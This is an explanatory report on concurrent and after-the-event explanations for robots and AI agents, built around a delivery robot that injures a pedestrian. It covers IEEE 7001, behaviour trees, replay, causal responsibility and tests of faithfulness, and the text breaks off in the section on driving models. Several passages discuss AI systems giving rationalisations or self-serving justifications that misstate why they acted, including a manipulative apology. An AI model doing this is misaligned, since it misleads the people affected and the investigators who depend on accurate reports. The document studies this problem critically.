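# Explanations During Operation and After the Event for Robots and AI Agents, and Whom Each Serves

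## The two kinds of explanation and the people who need them

Robots and AI agents act on their own in places where people work and travel, and people often want to know why one of them did what it did. An AI agent is software that takes actions by itself, such as sending messages or changing files. The machine can give its reasons while it is working, or someone can piece them together afterwards. The two kinds of explanation draw on different materials and usually reach different people, some of whom have a much better chance of checking them than others.

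Suppose a six-wheeled delivery robot is carrying groceries along a city pavement on a wet afternoon. It swerves left without warning and knocks down a woman walking past. She breaks her wrist, and the robot stops.

The customer, four streets away, wants to know within a few minutes whether the food is still coming, and may never learn that anyone fell. The remote operator, an employee who watches a dozen such robots over video links and can take over the controls, has a few seconds to find out what the robot has detected and whether it is about to move again, because the woman is lying in front of its wheels. ("Operator" alone will mean the company that runs the robots and usually holds their records.)

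The woman is a bystander, affected by the robot's behaviour but neither using nor operating it. While she is on the ground, she needs to know whether the robot will move and how to reach a person. That evening, she wants to know why it hit her and whether she did something to cause it. A month later, after losing wages, she wants to know who is accountable.

An investigator arrives days or weeks afterwards and wants to know what happened, to the fraction of a second, what caused it, and above all whether the other four hundred robots running the same software will do the same thing. A court may hear the case a year or two later. It has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and it needs evidence that both sides have had a chance to challenge.

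### When the explanation comes into being

A concurrent explanation is one that the system, or someone working with it, composes during operation, from just before an action to a few seconds after it. For example, a robot might announce "turning left, obstacle ahead" over its loudspeaker as its wheels turn. A post-hoc explanation is one that a person or machine composes after the event, from records, tests or questioning. Examples include an investigator's report and a robot's answer when an engineer asks it the next morning why it swerved.

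Whether an explanation is concurrent or after the event depends on when it is composed. People often confuse that moment with when the system records the data or when somebody receives the explanation. Suppose the delivery robot plans its route with a language model that writes out its reasoning before each manoeuvre. At 4.10 pm, half a second before the swerve, the model writes a line about an obstacle, and the company's server keeps it. The woman's lawyer reads that line the following February. If the lawyer treats this reasoning trace, the text a model writes on the way to an action, as an explanation, it is still a concurrent one. It did nothing for the woman on the pavement, but unlike anything the company writes later, it cannot have been shaped by knowledge of the accident. It may still be wrong about the cause.

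The engineer's summary the next morning is post-hoc even if every number in it dates from 4.10 pm. A post-hoc explanation may also use data newer than the event, because investigators can rerun the software on the recorded inputs and note what it does.

Even a sound explanation can fail if it comes too late. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, asked designers about a video site that tells creators, after the fact, why it moderated their work. One designer called this frustrating because a creator who had known the criteria beforehand could have made a different video. Similarly, a perfect account of the swerve is of little use to the remote operator, who has to decide now whether to reverse.

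In machine learning, "post-hoc" often has another meaning. It describes an explanation method applied to a model after training, as opposed to a model whose workings are readable by design. Suppose the robot, in the middle of the swerve, computes a heat map of the pixels that pushed its vision software towards "obstacle". A machine-learning researcher would call the heat map post-hoc because the model was already trained, but in this report it is concurrent because the robot computed it during the event.

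Neither term covers general information that people get in advance. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) calls this "prospective transparency", meaning an upfront description of how a system generally reaches its decisions. A leaflet through the woman's door about how delivery robots avoid obstacles might have helped her to give this one more room, but she could not have learned from it why this one turned.

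### Records, causes and justifications

The company might hand over three things about the swerve. The first is a line from the log: object detected at 16:10:03.2, steering command 25 degrees left at 16:10:03.6. The second is the sentence "the robot swerved because its vision software mistook a reflection in a puddle for a small dog". The third is the sentence "the robot gives way to animals, and it acted to avoid harm".

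The log line is only material for an explanation, since a reader can learn from it what happened and in what order without learning why. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes driverless cars for this problem, because their data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

The sentence about the puddle is a causal explanation. It implies a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Here, the claim is that the robot would have gone straight on if the pavement had been dry. An investigator could test this by editing the reflection out of the recorded images and running the software again. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour, and this one could turn out not to be.

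The sentence about animals is a justification. It gives a reason for thinking the action acceptable, and it can be true of the company's policy while omitting that there was no dog. A causal explanation may be exact without excusing the action. The court needs both, and it needs to know which one it is reading, since the company has an obvious interest in supplying the justification. One of the designers whom Schor and colleagues interviewed saw the same risk in a lender's explanation of a refused loan, which he called "just a justification from the provider" unless the applicant can act on it.

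Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) report in *IEEE P7001* that the engineers drafting the main technical standard in this area disagreed about whether it is safest to give everyone the record and let them draw their own conclusions. Some doubted that an explanation was even desirable, since it is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error that a plain log would not. On the other hand, a person may be able to inspect every part of a neural network and still not understand what the whole thing does. Both concerns apply in the delivery case, because the woman cannot read a log and the investigator should not rely on the robot's interpretation.

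### The IEEE 7001 standard

That standard is IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that also writes technical standards. According to IEEE, it grew out of a recommendation in *Ethically Aligned Design*, the institute's series of reports on the ethics of autonomous systems. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who chaired the working group, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), written early in the project, that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, and that different people need this for different reasons. The published standard keeps this principle and applies it to robots and to software such as chatbots, but IEEE doesn't advise designers on how to achieve it.

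Winfield and colleagues report that the draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest ("truthful" in the later wording), relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. The definition covers both explanations a robot gives during operation and those a company gives after the event. A justification alone would not meet it. But "relevant to the causes" is a looser requirement than faithfulness, so a true statement about one minor cause could meet it.

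The standard divides stakeholders into five groups:

- users, who need a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certifiers, who need evidence of how the maker tested the system
- accident investigators, who need to trace the events and internal decisions that led to the accident
- lawyers and expert witnesses, who need to interpret the investigators' findings and may also look into how the company manages quality and risk

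Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor checks whether the property described at a given level is present. The table gives the scales for users and investigators as Winfield and colleagues summarise them for robots. They left level 5 for users undefined, so the table's entry for it comes from the August 2021 draft, which Schor and colleagues used.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
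|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that captures and plays back the scene around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in an open or industry format that also covers high-level decisions |
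| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also holds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | Tools for visualising the log |

From level 3 upwards, users get finished explanations, while investigators get records and the means to read them, and compose the explanation themselves. Level 4 for investigators is unusual because the robot has to store its reasons as it acts, for someone who may read them months later. Storing them requires access to the control system's internals, which makers do not normally give to outsiders.

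The investigators' levels build on one another, while a maker can pick among the users' levels. The groups are also independent, so a high level for one doesn't imply a high level for the others. For example, a delivery robot could answer every "why did you just do that?" from its customer but keep no log, leaving nobody able to check its explanations.

The woman with the broken wrist, as a bystander, gets less. For the public and bystanders, level 1 requires that people be unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identify itself at the start of an interaction. A knee-high box on six wheels meets the first requirement by its appearance. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data that the system collects. Winfield and colleagues describe an invented hospital cleaning robot that reaches level 2 for this group without giving a reason for anything it does. Lights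 and sounds indicate what it is doing, physical cues show where its sensors are, and a public notice covers what data it stores and why.

The group's history may explain the gap. In Winfield's 2017 list, the group was "wider society", and it needed documentary-style science communication. That suits a citizen forming a view about robots in general, but it is little help to someone whom a particular robot has just hit. One could try to count the woman as a user, since the standard defines users to include people who have "only a brief interaction" with a system, but she would still need a robot that answers strangers.

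A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without giving details would be misleading, and that makers should state the level for each group.

Designers have been lukewarm about the standard's user levels. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers in late 2021 and interviewed 22, showing each interviewee one of the first three levels alongside a scenario from the standard. Four interviewees found the level appropriate, and half found it appropriate only under certain conditions. Ten of the 40 survey respondents said they were likely to provide the "why did you just do that?" function. Most participants worked at European technology companies, and the scenarios concerned loans and video moderation, so robot makers might answer differently.

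European officials Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, compared the draft standard with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, and scored its coverage at 0.75 for record-keeping and 0.22 for information to users. The second score is low partly because the Act's provisions on users deal largely with instructions for use. The officials also warned that some of the standard's higher levels demand explanations that might be hard to produce in practice, and that existing explanation methods might not reflect how a system actually reached its decision.

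They recommended that European standards bodies look for ways to use parts of the text. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with no revision under way in its working group. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has published a separate taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, of the information that different stakeholders need about AI systems. Europe has adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

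## How each kind of explanation is produced

IEEE 7001 sets out what different people should be able to learn from a robot, and leaves the methods to designers. A robot that has to explain itself within a second or two has no time to investigate, so its engineers list beforehand what might go wrong and give it a way to report each problem. Someone investigating after the event can look for causes the engineers didn't list, if the records and software still exist.

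### Behaviour trees and assumption checks

Many robots choose their actions with a behaviour tree, a diagram that breaks a task into goals, smaller goals and finally single actions. As Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025) describe in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, the software regularly sends a signal, called a tick, to the node at the top, and the tick travels down the branches from left to right. Each node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". The nodes at the ends of the branches either execute a command or check a condition, such as whether the battery has enough charge. The nodes above them combine the results. A sequence node works through its child nodes in order and fails as soon as one fails. A fallback node tries its child nodes in order until one succeeds, and fails only if all of them fail.

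The delivery robot's tree might have a sequence node "deliver order" above three others: "drive to address", "confirm customer" and "open lid". If "confirm customer" fails, "deliver order" fails too, and the names of those two nodes contain most of an explanation. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a robot with one arm and a wheeled base that collected screws for gearbox kits. When an action failed, the software put the names of the failed goal and the failed action into a fixed template, which gave "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The sentence is ungrammatical, but nobody has to write a separate one for every possible failure.

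That sentence doesn't help a co-worker much, though, because the tree alone shows which action failed but not why. The robot may have missed the screw because the bin was out of reach or because something blocked its camera, and the worker would have to move the bin in one case and clear the view in the other.

LeMasurier and colleagues therefore added assumption checkers, extra nodes that monitor the conditions an action relies on. In the branch for detecting a screw, one checker runs throughout and confirms that the head camera is still sending new images. Another tests a condition before an action starts, and four test the results afterwards. When a check fails, the robot gives the checker's description and the goal it can no longer reach, such as "the screw bin is empty, so I will not be able to pick screw". It can do this before attempting the action, and viewers rated these early explanations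 as better timed than those given after a failure. The co-worker can also check this explanation by looking in the bin.

The engineers inserted every checker by hand, so the robot could warn only about assumptions that someone had thought to write down. If nobody on the delivery robot's team had considered reflections in puddles, no checker would have fired before the robot swerved.

To explain more from a tree, Love and colleagues' software logs every change in the robot's state and every result a node returns. It also converts the tree into a causal model, which represents which variables depend on which, and engineers add what they know about the robot's surroundings. In one example, a social robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat from memory, and a caregiver asks why the robot ended the exercise instead of showing the sequence again. The software restores the state at that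 moment, changes one variable at a time in the model, and checks whether the decision changes. If no single change is enough, it tries pairs, then larger combinations. Here, the answer is that the person's frustration level was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence.

To test the method, Love and colleagues altered one trait of a simulated user, such as memory or attention, in each of 200 runs. The robot's behaviour changed in 196 of them, and each time the search included the altered trait among its reasons. The search took between 0.04 and 1.3 seconds. Two language models given the same information found the altered trait in 6 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, and took 2 to 24 seconds on average. Both models were small enough to run on a single computer, and Love and colleagues concede that a better-designed language-model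 system might do better.

The score was perfect partly because the simulated user followed the same causal rules that the engineers had given the explainer, which a real person would not do. The search also returned about ten unranked reasons on average, and up to 37, which is far too many for someone standing in front of a robot.

### Safety controllers and layered explainers

Robots that work near people may also have a safety controller, software that can override the planned action. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the controller record, for each decision, the action it selected, the safety limits active at the time, and the state of the people, the robot and the surroundings.

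In their example, a robot carries steel beams across a construction site. It has to stop if a worker comes within 1.5 metres, and to slow down or pause if its confidence in what it can see drops below 0.6. A forklift blocks its view, the confidence falls to 0.52, and the robot slows. If a worker asks why, the software looks up the active limit. If the worker asks why the robot didn't carry on, the software works out which limit carrying on would have broken. If the worker asks "what if I step back?", the software puts the worker's new position into a copy of the recorded state and applies the same limits again. Workers can explore alternatives this way, but their questions can't change the limits.

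The same rule triggers the slowdown and generates the explanation, so the explanation is unlikely to name the wrong rule. It can still repeat a mistake from the sensors. If the delivery robot's vision software mistook a reflection for a dog, a controller like this would explain that the robot swerved to keep its distance from an animal. That would describe the rule accurately, but the woman with the broken wrist would still not know what went wrong.

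Xu and colleagues have a rule-based prototype and a scripted conversation but have not tested either with users. In the script, a worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift, and the robot agrees provided the worker stays within one metre. There is no explanation of how this fits with the 1.5-metre limit.

A safety controller covers only one part of a robot. A home robot also has software for planning, navigation and speech, and a person who asks "why didn't you bring it?" doesn't know which part failed. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each part its own explainer and adds a selector to choose between them. The speech explainer uses a simple template, because the only failure it has to explain is running out of time. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read the logs. The explainer for asking people for help uses a counterfactual search like the one for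 behaviour trees. If one part has reported a failure, the selector calls that part's explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question.

The researchers staged 20 situations with a real robot in a studio apartment. In one, the robot was plugged into its charger, which disables autonomous navigation. Varying the tasks and the wording of the questions gave 180 cases. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which system each came from.

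| System | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |
| Every explainer, with the answers merged | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |

The merged answers usually contained the right cause, but explainers for parts that had worked added problems that did not exist. In the charger case, the merged answer correctly mentioned the charger but wrongly added that the robot's plan had left out the kitchen.

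HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of the 180 cases. Many real incidents would be harder, because the researchers had traced each staged situation to a single part of the robot. A swerve caused by both a vision error and an overcautious planner would need two explainers, but the tested version calls only one.

### Replay

After the event, an investigator can test a suspected cause by running the software again on the recorded inputs with one thing changed and comparing the results. To test whether the reflection in the puddle caused the swerve, she replays the recording once unchanged, to confirm that the software swerves again, and once with the reflection edited out. Without the unchanged run, she couldn't rule out that a different result came from an inaccurate replay.

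For this she needs all the inputs, including the camera images, the readings from other sensors, the map, any commands from the remote operator, and whatever the software remembered from earlier. Love and colleagues reconstruct that memory by starting at the beginning of the log and applying every change up to the moment in question. If the delivery robot kept only the last five seconds of data, the recording might begin after the vision software had labelled the reflection a dog.

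She also needs the software version that was running at the time. If the company has retrained its vision model since the accident, a replay on the new model doesn't test the software that was controlling the robot. So the company has to archive the old program, its settings, and the numerical weights the model learned in training.

Randomness is another problem, because some programs draw random numbers as they run, and language models often choose randomly among several likely next words. In their behaviour-tree experiments, Love and colleagues fixed the seed, the starting number that determines a random sequence. The HEXAR researchers set their language models to always choose the most probable word. If an investigator can't control the randomness, she can run each version many times and compare how often the robot swerves. A swerve in 95 of 100 runs with the reflection and 4 of 100 without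 it would still be strong evidence.

Replay gets harder once the robot behaves differently than it did in the recording. Suppose that, without the reflection, the software steers straight ahead. The recorded images after that point show the pavement from the wrong position, because the camera was turning left when it took them. The recording is enough to show that the steering command changes. To find out whether the robot would have passed the woman safely, the investigator also needs a simulator that can generate new images, and has to assume how the woman would have walked.

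### Surrogate models

When nobody can read the software that made a decision, because it is a neural network or because the company won't share it, a researcher can fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the system's choices. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The researchers fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to the states each agent encountered and the actions it took. To explain one action, they traced the path through the tree that led to it, such as "is room 2 unexplored?" followed by "is there rubble here?". A language model then turned the path into an explanation.

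The decision path gave the language model more reliable evidence than its own expectations. Some of the agents' moves fitted both a strategy of exploring every room first and one of dealing with rubble and victims as soon as they came into view. In 20 such cases where the agents were exploring, ten from the engineer and ten from the medic, GPT-4 never identified the strategy correctly when it had only examples of states and actions. With the decision path, it identified the strategy correctly in 90 per cent of these cases, but the immediate goal in only 35 per cent. In a study with 29 people, these explanations helped participants predict an agent's next move, but participants could not reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts.

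A surrogate can make the same choices as the original for different reasons. A surrogate for the delivery robot might contain the rule "swerves when the pavement is wet", which would predict the robot's behaviour quite well but leave out the reflection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that a surrogate matches the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation can be useful even so. That may be true for a co-worker who wants to know what the robot will do next, but the argument is much weaker for an investigator who has to find the fault.

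The decision tree also can't take images as input. Fitting it involves collecting the agent's choices in new situations that the tree's decisions lead to, so the researcher needs a working copy of the agent as well as its old logs.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a surrogate for driverless cars that uses data from real drives. The software sorts traffic situations into types, then counts how often the car takes each action in each type and how often each situation follows. An analyst lists goals the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. The car's "intention" towards a goal is the probability that the car will fulfil it from its current situation. If someone asks why the car stopped, the software can answer that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions.

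Montese points out that a high number may mean that the car tends to choose actions that serve the goal, or only that the road makes the goal easy to reach, and is working on a way to separate the two. Investigators also face the problem that a car that brakes because of a sensor fault could receive the same flattering explanation as one that brakes for a child, if the two situations look alike in the data.

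### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

Replay works well if changing one thing would have prevented the accident, but sometimes no single change would have. Suppose a robot has a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. To avoid false alarms, it brakes only when both detect a person. Both miss a pedestrian, and the robot hits her. If only one of them had detected her, the robot still would not have braked. Under the usual "but-for" test, something is a cause only if the accident would not have happened without it, so neither sensor's failure would count as a cause.

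The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation that handles such cases. Actual causation concerns the causes of one particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "rain causes accidents". The definition starts from a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine how each depends on the others. As Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set it out, a fact X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

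1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some setting of other variables, a contingency, under which changing X would have prevented the outcome and leaving X as it was would not. The outcome must also survive if one puts any of the remaining variables back to the values they really had.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.

The last part of condition 2 excludes potential causes that never took effect. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's throw would have decided whether the bottle broke if Suzy had not thrown, but it fails the condition because his rock never actually hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed in the scenario where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. An investigator faces the same pattern when a backup system would have given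 the same wrong command a moment later.

Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility. If X = x is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. If it is, its responsibility is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before X makes a difference. In an election that ends 6–5, each winning voter has responsibility 1, because one switched vote would have reversed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others have to switch before any one voter matters, so each has responsibility 1/6.

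Let C and L stand for the camera and the lidar, each equal to 1 if the sensor detects the pedestrian and 0 if it misses her. In the accident, both are 0.

Suppose first that the robot brakes when either sensor detects her. Changing C to 1 is enough to make it brake, so no other change is needed. Therefore k = 0, and the camera's miss has responsibility 1/(1 + 0) = 1. The lidar's miss also has responsibility 1, by the same reasoning.

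If the robot brakes only when C and L are both 1, changing C to 1 does not make it brake while L is 0. Once L is also changed to 1, whether the robot brakes depends on C. The camera's miss therefore matters only after one other change, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The lidar's miss also has a responsibility of 1/2.

Each miss scores higher under the more cautious "either" rule because one working sensor would have saved the pedestrian, so each failure was decisive. Under the other rule, repairing the camera alone would have made no difference. The scores under the "either" rule add up to 2, since they are not shares of a whole.

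Judgments of cause and responsibility also depend on which variables the model includes. If the choice of braking rule is itself a variable, the "both must agree" rule becomes a cause with responsibility 1/2, because if one sensor had been working, switching to the other rule would have made the robot brake. A model that treats the rule as fixed can't assign any responsibility to the people who chose it, so a court would want to know who chose the variables.

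Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility in this sense from blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility one would expect given what the person knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. They add that the law may care more about what someone should have known, and that their definitions leave out intentions, which matter for moral judgements.

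*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, reports an experiment with a group game in which players counted triangles. The responsibility measure predicted participants' judgments of the players better than a simple counterfactual test did. This gives some reason to think juries would find the scores intuitive, though judging players in a counting game is very different from judging an injury case.

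Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how to define a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, notes dozens of attempts to improve on them, and compares twelve formal versions of its own. Halpern's revision in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) is stricter because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. The revision doesn't change the result for the "either" rule, because anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl versions. It does change the result for the "both" rule, where neither miss is now a cause by itself, but the two together are the cause and each is part of it.

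### Searching for the causes of simulated crashes

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to driving. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues used a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They collected 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce it with all the others removed. They call this set a sufficient explanation.

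The researchers found that a naive search gives wrong answers. If the car crashes early, it never encounters the obstacles further along, so the explanation should include only obstacles that its lidar observed. Removing an obstacle can also make the car crash into a different one, which is not the crash they wanted to explain, so they counted a run as a match only if the car hit the same obstacle.

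The most thorough approach is to try every subset of the observed obstacles, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of simulations. The alternative is to estimate each obstacle's responsibility for the crash by removing random groups of obstacles. The software then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and discards any that aren't needed to reproduce it. The table shows the median number of simulation runs when the researchers allowed 200 runs for the estimate.

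| Obstacles on the track | Every subset | Guided by responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, typically two or three obstacles. It saved time only on the more crowded tracks, because on the others its 200 preliminary runs took longer than the whole exhaustive search. With only 100 preliminary runs, it was slower than the exhaustive search on tracks with 15 obstacles. If the software skipped the final step of discarding obstacles, it needed only about 205 runs, but its explanations included five to eight obstacles.

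Knowing a set of obstacles that is enough to cause a crash may not help prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash. Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they form what the paper calls a necessary explanation, the smallest set whose removal stops the system from failing in the same way.

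The delivery company's engineers would want a sufficient explanation to recreate the swerve in testing, and a necessary one to work out what has to change. The injured woman wants to know whether she did something to cause it. She needs something closer to a necessary explanation, because the answer depends on whether the robot would still have hit her if she had walked differently.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, using the first paper's simulator and a second one, MetaDrive. They did not let the software remove the obstacle the car hit, since that would prevent every crash without explaining anything. Guiding the search by responsibility reduced the number of runs for every type of track. The number fell from 300 to 66 on one track with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 on a MetaDrive curve with 19 obstacles. The most demanding track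 still took 2,305 runs, down from 3,169.

The method then uses the necessary explanations to generate altered scenes in which the car avoids the original crash. With 400 runs for each crash, it always succeeded in the simpler simulator. In MetaDrive it sometimes failed, but it succeeded more often than random changes or an earlier method called DeCaF. Its altered scenes were also closer to the original in almost every setting. The average time needed to process a crash ranged from about 7 to 27 minutes, much the same as for random changes.

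Both papers explain crashes in terms of the scene. Their methods can show that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered, but not what in the neural network made the car handle them badly. Both papers study only simulated crashes, where the obstacles stay still and the simulation gives the same result every time. On a pavement with people on it, the obstacles move and the outcome can vary.

### What the two families need

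| Method | Data | Access to the system | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption checks (LeMasurier and colleagues) | Live readings | Engineers build the checks into the control software | None given |
| Search over a behaviour tree (Love and colleagues) | A log of every state change, plus causal rules | The tree and its nodes | 0.04 to 1.3 seconds |
| Layered explainers (HEXAR) | Logs and status reports from each part | The robot's existing interfaces | 1.7 seconds on average |
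| Surrogate models (Zhang and colleagues) | Many examples of states and actions | A working copy, but not its internals | None given |
| Search by simulation (Yaacov and colleagues) | The full scene | A working copy, but not its internals | 7 to 27 minutes for 400 runs |

A robot can search through alternatives while it is operating, as the behaviour-tree method shows, but only if it can test each one quickly. In the memory exercise, Love and colleagues' software tested about 316 alternatives in half a second, or less than two milliseconds each, because it recalculated a small model of the robot's decisions. Yaacov and colleagues had to simulate a whole drive for each alternative, which took between one and four seconds, too long for a delivery robot that is about to swerve.

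More computing power would shorten the search, but waiting until after the event would still have other advantages. An investigator knows the outcome, so she can test whether a change prevents this particular collision, whereas a robot in motion would have to check for every collision that might happen. She also knows which objects the sensors had detected by then, which leaves fewer alternatives to test. She can repeat the scene hundreds of times while the robot is in a workshop.

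People who need an answer immediately can't wait for any of this. A quick report that the robot detected an animal on the right may be enough to make the remote operator check the video. The investigator can test that report properly, but she depends on the company to preserve the recording and the old software. She may not need to see the source code, because a sealed copy of the software that she can run as often as she likes would be enough for replay and search by simulation.

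## Tests of whether an explanation reports the real cause

Suppose again that the delivery robot's language model wrote a line about an obstacle half a second before the swerve. The robot might have swerved even if the model had not written that line, although the line sounds like the reason. Researchers have three main ways to test whether such an explanation is faithful.

Investigators can change the supposed cause, for example by replaying a robot's swerve with a reflection edited out of the images, and see whether the robot's explanation changes along with its behaviour. They can also keep the images the same and replace the explanation with, for example, "the pavement is clear". If the robot still swerves, the original explanation probably didn't cause the swerve.

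Another test is to plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. If an engineer adds a note to a robot's instructions saying that the order is late, and the robot drives faster, a faithful explanation of its speed would include the late order. This test works only if the note changes the speed, because an explanation need not include something that made no difference.

### The argument against rationalisations

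Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that unfaithful explanations are a special problem for robots that share space with people. They are concerned with rationalisations, which are accounts built afterwards that make sense of what a robot did but have no reliable connection to how it decided. A chess program doesn't need to explain its moves for them to work, but people near a robot use its explanations to decide what to do next. If a robot tells a parent that it stopped because it saw a child, the parent will expect it to stop for the next child too.

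A rationalisation may fit everything the robot has done so far and still be a poor guide to the real cause. Arnold and colleagues borrow an example from the philosophy of science. Anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. Similarly, a rationalisation or a surrogate model may predict a robot's behaviour from a pattern that plays no part in producing it.

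They want explanations to be accurate about causes, the robot's purposes and the social norms it follows. Rationalisation does most harm in explanations about social norms. They call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to say "I'm sorry if I've hurt you, I'm just trying to help" when nothing in its software represents helping. They also describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited on a dropped kerb for a crossing light and left a student in a wheelchair stuck in the road. The robot had no concept of blocking somebody, so any explanation it gave in those terms would have been invented.

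Their remedy is to write a robot's goals and norms into its software in formal logic. In their example, a robot is shopping for its owner and can afford either a watch or a pair of glasses, but not both. One rule tells it to leave the shop with as many objects as possible. Another forbids shoplifting:

G ¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never leave the shop holding any object x that it has not bought. This rule has the higher priority, and no number of extra objects can outweigh it. If the owner asks why the robot brought back only the watch, it can cite the rule against shoplifting, which did determine its choice.

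The remedy suits robots that run on explicit rules, but a neural network that steers from camera images has no such rules to quote. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that even their own method needs to run faster for real-world use. Their argument also depends less on timing than the word "afterwards" suggests, since an investigator who replays the swerve a month later may find its real cause, and an explanation the robot composes during the swerve may be a rationalisation.

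### One network with two outputs

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, treat timing as the solution. They start from the failings of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. In sanity checks published in 2018, many of these maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Patapati and colleagues conclude that a car should produce its action and its verbal reason in the same forward pass (a single run of calculations through the network), which they write "eliminates potential mismatches".

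The explanations XYZ-Drive gives may not report the real cause of the car's actions. Its network produces an "act" token, which goes to a small component that sets the steering and speed, and a "reason" token, which starts a short text explanation. Both tokens draw on the same camera image, map and destination, but the steering component doesn't read the text. The training formula rewards accurate steering, smooth driving and avoiding collisions, and has no term for the explanation. A separate collision predictor can also override the network's command, in which case the cause of the car's action lies outside the network that writes the explanation.

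XYZ-Drive completed 95 per cent of its test drives successfully, but Patapati and colleagues did not test whether its reasons matched its actions. Two outputs of one network can easily have different causes. A bright patch in the image might make the delivery robot turn, while the part that produces text has only learned that the word "obstacle" tends to go with a turn.

According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some driving models separate the text from the path in this way because writing out the reasoning first is too slow for real-time driving. Where the delay is acceptable, designers can have the model write its reasons first and then use them as an input to the action. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to control a robot arm and describe its next step in a single sequence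 of output. Its actions were slightly more accurate when they came before the description, but in that order the description cannot have influenced the action. The researchers scored the descriptions against reference captions, so a high score would show that the model described the task well, but not why the arm moved.

### Changing the reasons in driving models

Reasons given before an action can influence it, but may not. Most of the recent tests for this influence use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and movements. The driving versions typically write a short piece of reasoning, then predict the car's path over the next few seconds.

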